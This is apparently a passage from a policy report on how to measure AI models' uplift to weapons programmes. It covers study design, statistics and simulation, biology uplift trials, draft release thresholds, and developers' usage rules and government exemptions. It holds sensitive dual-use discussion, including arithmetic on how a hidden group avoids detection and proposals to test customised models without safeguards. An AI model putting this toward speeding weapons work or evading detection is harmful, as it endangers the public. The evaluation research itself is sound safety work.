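| Mostly shop-bought parts | 2% | 8% | 1 without, 4 with |
| Needs a factory | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.05 without, 0.2 with |

The model quadruples each group's chance of success with either weapon. For the shop-bought weapon, about three more of the 50 groups succeed. For the factory-made weapon, the chance that at least one group succeeds rises from about 5% to 18%. An assessment that reported only the fourfold increase would hide this difference.

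The effects of help at several stages multiply. If the model also doubled the chance of getting through production, the chance of success would rise eightfold in each row. A tool that is moderately useful for materials, production and testing could therefore help more new actors succeed than one that is excellent only at design. In practice, however, the chances are rarely independent. A group with a good engineer is more likely to have a good workshop, and a police force that finds one group may also find its supplier and several other groups.

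Speed can also affect whether a hidden group finishes its project. If the group has a 5% chance of being discovered each month, a project that takes 24 months has about a 29% chance of finishing undetected. Cutting it to 18 months raises that to about 40%. But if the faster route needs more conspicuous purchases that raise the monthly risk to 8%, the chance falls to about 22%, which is worse than taking the full 24 months.

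## How to run an end-to-end uplift study

An end-to-end uplift study would give similar teams the same brief, let some of them use an AI model, and compare how long each team takes to deliver a usable product. Researchers have come closest to this in biology, where AI appeared to help novices by very different amounts in desk-based and laboratory studies.

### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

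The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), compared with people who had only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It has tried out some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check the marking.

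An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the two groups' success rates. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would put the model group at 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain on written tests, where models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

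In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in the lab. They recruited the participants, mostly undergraduates, from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of relevant lab experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

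For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

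| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Organisers' forecast for the core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' forecast for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |

Nine successes are too few to compare two groups. The result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have made success somewhat less likely.

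The model group did get further. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they mastered cell growing about six days sooner. They also first requested materials earlier than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The desk studies and the laboratory trial used different people, models and tasks, so their results don't differ only because planning differs from doing. AISI reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model, and those who used it more succeeded more often. But Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use and success at growing cells. Even their trial covered only part of the path, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the five tasks into one project.

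### A harmless product to build

A hardware study could ask each team to build a river buoy that measures the water's depth and temperature and radios the readings every hour. The buoy is harmless, but building it requires a waterproof case, electronics, software, purchased parts, outdoor trials and a way to make many copies.

Each team would receive a written requirement, a budget and a workshop. Timing would start on the day the requirement arrives. To measure fielding and not just production, it would stop only when the team had made 50 buoys that pass inspection, shown that the buoys are reliable enough, and trained volunteers who then put them in the river and collected readings.

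To test reliability, independent testers could pick 16 buoys at random and run them outdoors for two weeks. If none failed, the team would have demonstrated 90% reliability at 80% confidence. The study needs a limit on retries, because a bad product can pass by luck. If each buoy had only an 80% chance of lasting the two weeks, the team would have a 3% chance of passing a single test but a 13% chance of passing at least one of five. Requiring a fresh batch for every retry would also discourage teams from retrying in the hope of a lucky pass.

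The researchers should also record the dates of the first and tenth accepted buoys, since some actors want only a few units. They should log each stage using the manufacturing, testing and integration measures from earlier sections. If teams with AI finish no sooner, the researchers can use the log to tell whether the model failed to help or all the teams were waiting for the same supplier.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third group in which the AI works alone, to find out whether people add anything or only pass on the model's answers. A model can't assemble a buoy, so the nearest equivalent would be technicians who carry out its instructions without adding engineering judgement. That group would show what an actor with technicians but no engineers could achieve.

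Researchers should publish the outcome and the analysis plan before the teams start, or file them with a trusted body if the details are sensitive. Hong and colleagues registered theirs, then found that some standards were too strict. They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, after the trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used models. A hardware study will probably need similar corrections, which are safe only if researchers make them before learning which teams used AI.

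### Making the groups comparable

Random assignment stops the most eager or skilled teams from choosing the model, but in a small study it doesn't guarantee that strong teams are split evenly between the groups. Suppose 5 of 20 teams are much stronger than the rest. If researchers assign ten teams to each group at random, there is about a 30% chance that at least four of the strong teams end up in the same group. A better method is to give every team a short engineering test first, pair teams with similar scores, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the model.

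Teams also differ in how well they use AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models before assigning them to groups, but some people in the model group used almost no AI, and 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A year-long study has time for several weeks of training and should include it, since a determined actor would learn to use the tool properly.

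Both groups should have the same total budget, and teams with AI should pay their model fees from it. The study would then measure what the same money buys with and without the model. Teams should order parts from real suppliers and wait for real deliveries. Stocking a storeroom in advance would remove one of the delays most likely to limit the gain from AI.

Leakage, in which the control group uses AI without permission, is much harder to prevent over a year than over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues supplied the computers, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and switched off the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Engineers in a hardware study would have phones at home and would use design software with built-in AI.

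Even modest leakage makes an effect much harder to detect. If the model doubles the rate at which teams finish, but a quarter of the control teams secretly use it and gain the full benefit, the measured ratio falls from 2 to about 1.6, and the study needs more than twice as many completed projects to detect it. Information can also spread between groups through conversation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people interact, so teams that share a building should all be in the same group.

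Alternatively, the control group could use an older model that anyone can download, since by late 2026 the tools people already have include AI. This design would measure what a new model adds, which is what a company wants to know before releasing it, and would remove much of the control group's temptation to cheat. It would not measure how much AI in general has sped up the fielding of weapons, and the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

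### Teams that never finish

Some teams will still be working when the study ends, and others will give up. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, includes these teams by using the time each one worked without finishing.

Suppose ten teams start. One finishes in month eight, so nine-tenths are still working. Another leaves the study in month nine because its members move away. A third finishes in month ten, when eight teams remain, so seven-eighths of those continue. The estimated share still unfinished is 9/10 × 7/8, or 79%, so about 21% would have finished by month ten. Excluding the team that left would give 22%, and counting it as a failure would give 20%.

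The method assumes that teams that left would have done about as well as those that stayed. This is reasonable if people leave because they are moving house, but not if they leave because the project is going badly. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not finishing in their main analysis. A hardware study should calculate its results both ways, once with the method's assumption and once counting teams that left as not finishing, and report whether the answer changes.

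### How many teams a study needs

In a survival study, the precision depends on the number of projects that finish, not the number that start. A standard formula gives the number of completed projects, d, in two equal groups together:

d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the ratio of the two groups' completion rates. A group's completion rate is the share of its still-working teams that finish in a given week. z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers will accept, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level. z₂ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance (80% power).

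The formula comes from the standard error of ln HR, which is about 2/√d, where d is the number of completed projects. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true ln HR has to be z₁ + z₂, or about 2.8, standard errors from zero. Setting ln HR equal to 2.8 × 2/√d and solving for d gives the formula. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate takes about 66 completed projects, and detecting a 1.5-fold increase takes about 191.

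A study needs more projects to meet stricter statistical standards. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so they want at least 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding fragile results and sets the significance level at 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect.

| Completed projects needed | 5% significance, 80% power | 5% significance, 95% power | 0.5% significance, 95% power |
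|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold completion rate | 191 | 317 | 483 |
| 2-fold completion rate | 66 | 109 | 166 |
| 5-fold completion rate | 13 | 21 | 31 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. A study designed to detect a gain that large would be cheap, but it would miss most of the effects that matter in a state's weapons programme, where even a 1.5-fold gain could bring a missile into service years earlier.

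Researchers also have to translate the hazard ratio into time saved. If the completion rate stays constant, doubling it halves the typical time to finish. But hardware teams are very unlikely to finish in the first months, and their completion rate rises as the work progresses. If it rises with the square of the time elapsed, doubling it shortens the typical project by only about 21%, so researchers shouldn't describe a hazard ratio of two as "twice as fast". In that case, they could detect a time saving of about a fifth with 66 completed projects.

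The study needs to recruit enough teams to allow for those that don't finish. If half the control teams finish by the deadline and the model doubles the rate, about three-quarters of the AI teams will finish, and the study needs 106 teams to get 66 completions. Detecting a 1.5-fold gain takes about 334 teams. With four engineers per team, at an invented $150,000 each for a year, labour alone would cost $64 million for the smaller study and $200 million for the larger one. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year.

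If the task is so hard that only 6.6% of control teams finish, as in the biology trial, the study would need nearly 700 teams to detect a doubling of that rate. A pilot should therefore run the whole task with real teams, and the researchers should adjust the brief until about half of the teams without AI finish in time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers gave beginners a common laboratory procedure and watched what they did and how. Watching a few buoy teams could reveal an unclear brief or a missing tool before the expensive main study begins.

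### Measuring stages and simulating the whole path

Researchers who can't afford 106 teams for a year can run a short experiment on each stage and combine the results in a computer simulation. Some teams would design a buoy, others would set up production from a finished design, and others would find planted faults in an assembled buoy. Each experiment might last two weeks, and one team could do several, so the researchers would collect far more completed tasks for the same money.

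The simulation then runs an imaginary project thousands of times. In each run, it picks a duration for every stage at random from the times that real teams recorded, and decides by a weighted coin toss whether the product passes its test. If the product fails, the project repeats the necessary stages. The simulation adds up the time, including deliveries and queues. Running it separately with the times from teams with and without AI gives two sets of finishing dates, which an analyst can use to estimate the typical time saved or the chance of finishing by a given month.

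Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used a related approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In a controlled exercise, people with little technical training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts who didn't know which plans were written with a model's help rated every stage for accuracy and completeness. They also estimated the chances that each stage and the whole plan would succeed.

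One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second. A second group planned only without it, and a third planned with it from the start. Experts sometimes rated the model-assisted instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological plans. The comparison between the two days is weaker than the comparison between groups because no group had a second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time.

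Rating every stage can show where a plan is weakest. But the ratings are experts' opinions of plans that nobody carried out, so they would be poor inputs for a simulation unless researchers had checked similar estimates against real work.

### Where the simulation can go wrong

Separate experiments can miss how stages affect each other. In the invented buoy project below, design takes three months without AI and one with it. Each round of building and testing takes nine months without AI and seven with it, and a failed test means another full round.

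| Buoy project | Design | Each round of building and testing | Chance that a round passes | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 months | 9 months | 50% | 21 months |
| With AI, same chance of passing | 1 month | 7 months | 50% | 15 months |
| With AI, designs contain more hidden faults | 1 month | 7 months | 40% | 18.5 months |
| With AI, designs are easier to build | 1 month | 7 months | 60% | 12.7 months |

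If every production team in the stage experiment received the same expert design, the researchers would enter 50% in both cases and predict a saving of six months. The true saving could be anywhere from 2.5 to 8.3 months, depending on how hard the designs produced with AI are to build. Researchers can measure much of this effect by giving half of the production teams designs from teams that used AI and the other half designs from teams that didn't.

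People who succeed at one stage also tend to succeed at others. Before the biology trial, the organisers simulated the core sequence of tasks, giving the internet group a 53% chance of growing cells, 58.5% of assembling the DNA and 42% of producing the virus. If these were independent, the chance of completing all three would be 13%. The organisers assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells were more likely to produce the virus, which raised the forecast to 18.8%.

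The real figure was 6.6%. The forecast for growing cells was close, at 53% against 55%, but the forecast for the whole sequence was almost three times too high because the other two tasks proved much harder than the pilots and experts had suggested. The forecast for the model group was even further off because it also assumed large gains from AI at the later stages.

Unrelated errors partly cancel out. If a path has four equal stages and the measured time for each is uncertain by 20%, the total is uncertain by about 10%. But if all four experiments made the same mistake, such as using tasks that were too simple, the total would be wrong by the full 20%. The simulation's margin of error doesn't include this error, because it covers only the random variation between teams.

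Analysts also have to fill gaps with experts' estimates, typically for stages that are too slow or dangerous to test. These estimates can be too high, as the biology forecasts were when experts and superforecasters expected models to more than double the completion rate. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science. Researchers can ask the same experts to predict the results of stages they are about to measure, then give less weight to those who predict badly. The final report should also give the result assuming that AI saves no time at any unmeasured stage, to show how much of the estimated saving depends on the experts' guesses.

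A small end-to-end trial would help check the simulation. Ten or twenty teams could not establish the size of the uplift on their own, but they could reveal errors such as simulated projects finishing in six months when real ones take a year.

### Whether a harmless product predicts weapons work

A proxy system is useful only if a model that speeds up the harmless project would also speed up the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on several characteristics, calculating how similar they are, and checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest, as a possible standard, that a proxy explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on unseen tasks. A proxy that barely met this standard would leave about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so it would be weak evidence about any particular weapon.

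For hardware, researchers could first check whether the buoy results predict results for other harmless products, such as a portable water pump or a weather station. They could then try unarmed military equipment, such as a field radio or a training simulator, which goes through the same approvals, suppliers and tests as many weapons. If the uplift differed greatly between the buoy and the radio, researchers should not assume a similar uplift for a missile.

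Studying a harmless product, such as a buoy, in place of a guided weapon could bias the result in either direction. Manuals, hobbyists' videos and open designs are plentiful for ordinary products, so a model may give better help with buoys than with guided weapons, and the study would overstate the uplift. But the control group can find the same material online. Where public information is scarce, a model that can reason its way to an answer might give a larger advantage, and in that case the study would understate the uplift.

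People may also use AI differently when mistakes are dangerous. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field, on subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. The scientists were reluctant to rely on AI where an error could ruin months of work, found it hard to use in places such as cleanrooms, and thought it couldn't match an experienced colleague's feel for the job. The sample was small and the views were mostly about chatbots, but workers in a factory that handles explosives could be similarly cautious. Teams building buoys risk much less and may follow the model's advice more readily.

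Some weapons work, including making explosives and live firing, has no safe proxy. Analysts can keep these stages at their historical length in the simulation, then test how the answer changes if AI shortens them a little. The proxy study would then measure how much AI helps with the other work, while its effect on these stages would be a stated assumption.

### Models that change during the trial

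During the eight-week biology trial, the organisers gave the model group access to two newly released models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 arrived about six weeks in and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so neither had much time to affect the result. Several new generations of models would come out during an 18-month hardware study.

Researchers can freeze the model for the whole trial, which makes the result easier to interpret and repeat. But the model may be well behind the best by the time they publish. They would also need the developer's promise not to withdraw or alter it, or an open-weight model that they can store themselves. If they allow upgrades instead, they measure the value of having whatever model is current, which is closer to what a real actor would experience, but they can't attribute the result to a particular model.

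A compromise is to start new groups of teams every few months, each with its own control teams and a frozen copy of the latest model. Comparing the groups would show whether uplift is growing, but each group would be too small to give a precise answer. The control teams would also improve as ordinary software got better.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how scores and uplift were related in studies of older models. Developers would repeat the human trial only occasionally, or when the forecast passed a danger level. This could work for short tasks, where researchers can study many models. Whole hardware projects might yield only three or four results, which many different formulas would fit equally well. The biology trial is another reason for caution, because models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices only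 a modest gain in the laboratory.

Repeating the short stage experiments with each new model would be more reliable. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind. The solutions they document include standard task libraries and versioned evaluation software, which would let a later team run the same experiment on a different model. The tasks have to stay private, or later models may be trained on the answers.

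### Representing a state programme

Researchers can recruit students or small engineering firms to stand in for a small group, but they can't recruit a rival's missile programme. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or classified networks, and should not try to. A study can still reproduce the features that most affect the speed of fielding.

Established manufacturers are the closest available substitute for the state's engineers and factories because they have production lines, suppliers and specialists who have worked together for years. The researchers would have to add the state's procedures, for example by requiring each firm to send its design to a review board that meets every three months and by releasing the money once a year. If the model helps a firm submit a better proposal, the proposal might pass at the first meeting and avoid a three-month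 wait. A study without the board would miss both that gain and the delays that no model can remove.

A state could also get more from a model than a firm with an ordinary subscription could. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, train it on its engineering records and pay for far more computing. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying such conditions, along with users' training and the software around the model. A study of states should therefore give at least some firms a customised model without safeguards.

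Few manufacturers would lend a whole production line to an experiment, so a study could not get 66 completed projects. A paired design would help, with each firm running two similar projects and a coin toss deciding which one uses AI. Comparing projects within a firm removes the effect of differences between firms, which are likely to be large. If the finishing times of two projects in the same firm had a correlation of 0.8, the study would need only about a tenth as many firms as it would if each ran a single project. The disadvantage is leakage, because engineers who use AI can share what they learn from it with colleagues on the other project.

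Governments could learn more from their own programmes by giving a new model to contractors in random order, as the US Navy could do with its Ship OS software. The results would probably be classified, and they would reflect that country's own bureaucracy. An analyst could put a rival's approval times into the simulation, but would have to estimate them from intelligence reports.

Analysts should first test the simulation on weapons programmes that finished before modern AI. They could calibrate it on some of these programmes, then use it to predict the dates of the others. If those predictions were wrong by several years, a prediction that AI would save nine months would deserve little confidence.

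## Turning the measurements into decisions

Suppose a study concludes that a new AI model would let a rival state field a missile nine months sooner. If a government had expected the missile in 36 months and needs 30 months to field a defence, the defence would now arrive three months late instead of six months early. If the estimate were instead a range of two to 14 months, the missile would arrive anywhere from four months after the defence to eight months before it. The government would still have to decide whether to pay for a faster defence, but it would know how much time it might need to make up. It could not make this calculation from a score of 80% on a design test.

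A developer's choices are cruder. Before releasing a model, it has to decide which requests to block, which customers may use the model with fewer safeguards, and whether to publish the weights, which it can't undo. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. For that decision, Anthropic only had to know whether the model had crossed a threshold. Developers' frameworks contain no such threshold for conventional weapons.

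### Tasks and outcomes

A threshold can be based on a task the model can do, such as writing flight software that passes a fixed set of simulated launches. Evaluators can run the same test on every new model within days, and the result is hard to dispute. A threshold can also be based on a change in the outcome, such as a missile being fielded a year sooner. This kind of threshold is much closer to the harm, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the model.

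For AI research, Anthropic assesses both which tasks a model can do and how much it speeds up progress. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It reported separately that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

Anthropic sets the acceleration threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Both statements can be true because writing code is only part of the work. If it took 40% of the time needed for each advance (an invented figure), doing it instantly would speed up progress by a factor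 of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Instant coding could double the pace only if coding had taken at least half the time.

The rest of the definition would matter for weapons too. A missile factory might double its deliveries for one quarter by clearing a backlog of nearly finished units, but that would not be a sustained change. It might also double its output after adding 50% more machines. If output rises in proportion to machines, the added machines account for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of at most 1.33 for AI.

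Outsiders have found the acceleration threshold hard to check. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research now, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, relying mainly on the model's performance on the long, difficult ones, so its evidence about acceleration came largely from task tests. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that the earlier model had already saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomy, leaving the company to decide by impression.

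The precedent is weaker for weapons than for AI research because Anthropic was measuring the pace of its own work with its own records, and no developer has comparable records of a foreign missile programme.

### A definition of "material uplift"

Gupta and colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to turn uplift into a decision rule, and their study of attack plans supplied a model for rating each stage of a path. Before collecting data, they specified the actor (a non-expert, usually with at least one college course in the subject), the tools that actor would have anyway (an ordinary search engine) and the stages a plan had to cover. Each scenario also had a budget, which was $7,500 for all but the nuclear one.

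A gain counts as material only if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of measures tested. It must also equal at least a tenth of the measure's range and appear both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise an existing one.

The study also had a task-based criterion, under which experts judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model passed in all four domains.

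| Domain | Plans with expert-level instructions | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The developer used the rule for material uplift to distinguish the radiological result from the chemical one. The two would have seemed equally worrying if it had looked only at the instructions. The developer then trained the model against the kinds of help that had caused the radiological gain, updated its filters, and repeated the tests until the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

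A fielding threshold could copy the structure, but not the size of the required gain. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points. In the previous comparison of states and armed groups, the small group's chance of success rose from 2% to 8%. That quadrupled its chances, but the six-point gain would fall below the threshold. Anthropic's factor of two would fail in the opposite case, where a small relative gain has a large absolute effect. Bringing a 120-month missile programme forward by nine months speeds it up by a factor of only 1.08, but at 100 missiles a month it gives the rival 900 more.

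A draft threshold for states might cover any model that would let a state with missile factories field a new guided missile at least 12 months sooner than it could with the tools available in January 2025, in the same numbers and with the same reliability. Thresholds for other actors need different wording.

| Actor | Weapon class | Draft threshold (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| State with missile factories | Guided missiles | Fielded 12 months sooner |
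| State-backed group with workshops and territory | Guided rockets | Fielded six months sooner |
| Small group without a sponsor | Armed drones made mostly from shop-bought parts | Chance of fielding within two years rises by five percentage points |

Governments would have to choose the real figures, preferably based on how long they need to respond. If a defence usually takes a year longer to field than the warning allows, a speedup of even a few months matters a great deal. It may not matter at all for a weapon that existing defences already stop.

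The fixed date in the draft prevents a slow drift. If each new model saves three months compared with the one before it, five models save 15 months in total, but none crosses a 12-month line when compared only with its predecessor. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry about existing frameworks, in which several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. This could let standards weaken across the whole industry. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without anything to measure, whereas a number of months could at least be checked.

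The rule also has to cover inconclusive results, which will be common because large hardware trials are expensive. Suppose a study estimates that AI saves nine months, with a 95% interval from three months lost to 21 months saved. The saving is not statistically significant, but the result is also consistent with a saving of 12 months. A developer that acts only on proven gains would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out the harm would add safeguards. If the model stays on the company's servers, temporary safeguards are reasonable because the company can remove them later. Publishing the weights is permanent, so the developer should first have to show that the gain is below the threshold.

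### Does fielding show up too late?

The main objection to these measurements is that they come too late. A state that starts a ten-year programme with a 2026 model will field the weapon in the mid-2030s, long after the model is obsolete and too late to change its safeguards. A design score is available before release, so on this view it is the only timely warning, even if it is a poor measure of harm.

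The objection is correct about finished weapons, and it is a good reason to keep running design tests. For weapons that are mostly software, or that a group can assemble from shop-bought parts, a high design score may be a fairly good warning. But the chemical result above shows that a task score can suggest a danger that the outcome does not support, and a design test does not measure AI's help with the other stages.

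Measuring individual stages gives an earlier warning than measuring fielding, and a more relevant one than measuring design. Researchers can work backwards from the threshold to the stage result that should cause concern. Suppose the 120-month programme spends 40 months diagnosing failures, repairing the weapon and testing it again, and nothing else holds it up during that time. A 30% cut would save 12 months. A developer could therefore run a two-week experiment with planted faults in a harmless product, and treat a 20% cut in the time to a verified repair as the trigger, which leaves a margin for error.

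Such a trigger would fit the if-then commitments that companies already make. Stelling and colleagues want the safeguards to have a measurable standard too. Here the standard might be that filters catch at least 95% of test requests for help with failed weapon trials. If the company couldn't meet that standard, it would delay the release.

Signs from real weapons programmes arrive later but would show whether the experiments had predicted anything.

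| Sign | When it could appear | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design score | Before release | Rises even if design was not holding anyone back |
| Stage experiments on harmless products | Weeks to months | Short tasks may not resemble a real programme |
| Time from a failed weapon test to the next attempt | Months to years | Also falls if a government drops reviews |
| Number of weapon tests a year | A year or more | More tests can mean more failures |
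| Weapons produced | Several years | New factories may explain the rise |

Outsiders can sometimes count tests, because a large missile launch is hard to hide, but small counts are noisy. If a country averages four tests a year and they occur independently, it will reach eight or more by chance in about one year in 20. An analyst who waits for eight before raising the alarm would miss a doubling of the average in the first year almost half the time. Over two years, with the threshold set at 14 tests, the chance of catching the doubling rises to about 73%.

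Recovered weapons can help with production counts. If serial numbers run consecutively from 1, and investigators recover k weapons at random, of which the highest number is m, a standard estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1

If the highest serial number on five recovered rockets is 60, the factory had made an estimated total of about 71. If the highest on five more, recovered a year later, is 240, the estimate rises to 287. Allied statisticians used this kind of reasoning to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. A manufacturer can defeat the method by scrambling the serial numbers, and it works only after someone has used or lost the weapons.

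Neither count can be used to tell whether AI caused a change, because more money, a war or a new factory would affect it in much the same way. The counts are more useful for catching a bad forecast. If an assessment predicted that a rival would halve the time between a failed test and the next attempt, and after three years that gap has not shortened, the forecasters should lower their estimate of uplift.

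### Who could do the measuring

Developers can run stage experiments before release and see what users ask their models to do, but they can't see what happens in the factory, so Anthropic saw only part of the Yemeni cell's programme. A developer also has a commercial interest in the result, and few have strong internal checks on it. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies no marks for involving internal auditors.

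Defence ministries hold dated records of every test, repair and delivery in their own programmes, and their intelligence services estimate the same for rivals, but most of this is secret. Ministries may also have reasons to slant the figures, since a fast-moving rival helps to justify a larger budget and a successful AI contract reflects well on whoever signed it.

Public institutes are well placed to combine the two. A ministry could measure repair times at contractors before and after they adopt a model, then give the institute only the percentage change, which would keep the programme's dates and faults secret. The institute could compare that percentage with the results of its own experiments and tell the developer whether the model had crossed the threshold. The US centre is the most likely candidate for this role because its agreements already allow classified testing, though its small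 budget would cover few trials.

METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, which suggests how much access an institute might get. That is long enough to run a model alone through prepared tasks, but too short to recruit and train engineers and compare them with a control group. An institute could save time by running the control teams in advance, leaving only the teams with the new model to test. It would still need several weeks, and it would have to repeat the control runs periodically as ordinary engineering software improved.

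### A rule wider than the tests

Anthropic forbids help with weapons without waiting for a measurement. Its *Usage Policy*, which every user of its models must follow, bans using them to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) dates the latest version to 8 October 2026, with effect from 12 November. Anthropic had already banned weapons development, but the new wording specifies that this includes control software, the components that make a weapon work, and the arming of drones, because people had tried to use its models for such work.

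The rule therefore covers much more of the path to a fielded weapon than the company's published drone tests do.

| Part of the path | What Anthropic forbids | What its drone tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designing, developing or modifying weapons | Writing flight software for a simulated drone |
| Systems integration | Fitting weapons to drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms | Nothing, as the simulated drone comes assembled |
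| Testing | Testing weapons, or writing software for those tests | Learning from a fixed number of simulated launches |
| Production | Producing weapons | Nothing |
| Buying | Acquiring weapons illegally or evading export controls | Nothing |
| Use | Software for targeting, fire control or engagement | Simulated guidance and payload drops |

A company can reasonably forbid uses of AI whose effects it hasn't measured. A broad rule is easy to write, and it would be odd to allow help with making a missile just because nobody had calculated how much time it saved. But the company has to enforce the rule on requests that often look ordinary. Anthropic does not exclude any industry, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll. It also allows users to generate machining code, and does not apply its extra controls on physical equipment if a qualified person reviews the code first. A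 request for code to cut an aluminium housing is therefore acceptable if the housing is for a pump and forbidden if it is for a missile, even though the two requests may be worded identically.

Measuring how much time a model saves at each stage would help with enforcement, because no company can examine every factory's questions. If experiments found that a model saved weeks on failed tests but only hours on machining code, investigators could concentrate on accounts with questions about failed tests of suspicious products.

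### When the customer is the developer's own government

Anthropic may agree to different usage limits with a government customer, suited to that customer's public mission and legal powers, if it judges the limits and safeguards adequate. A model could then speed up one state's weapons work under contract while Anthropic treats the same help to another state as misuse.

The terms of such deals can cause conflict. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic responded that it would work with the department on a smooth transition for American troops and military operations. The dispute was about two uses, and a company can object to those while still being willing to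 help its government field other weapons sooner.

The case for exempting one's own government starts with the legal right of states to arm themselves. A democracy that fields air defences sooner may deter an attack or save a city from bombardment, and voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons. If a company refuses to help, rivals with their own models will continue anyway, so equal treatment could leave the more accountable side weaker. On this view, fielding an interceptor nine months sooner is a benefit, and a threshold should not count it as harm.

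People on the other side point out that governments export weapons, lose them in battle and eventually hand them to successors with different aims. A rival that sees faster production may speed up its own, leaving both countries with larger arsenals but no more security. Speed can also mean less testing, which puts the state's own soldiers and nearby civilians at risk. A developer with a large defence contract is badly placed to judge whether its customer's acceleration is harmless.

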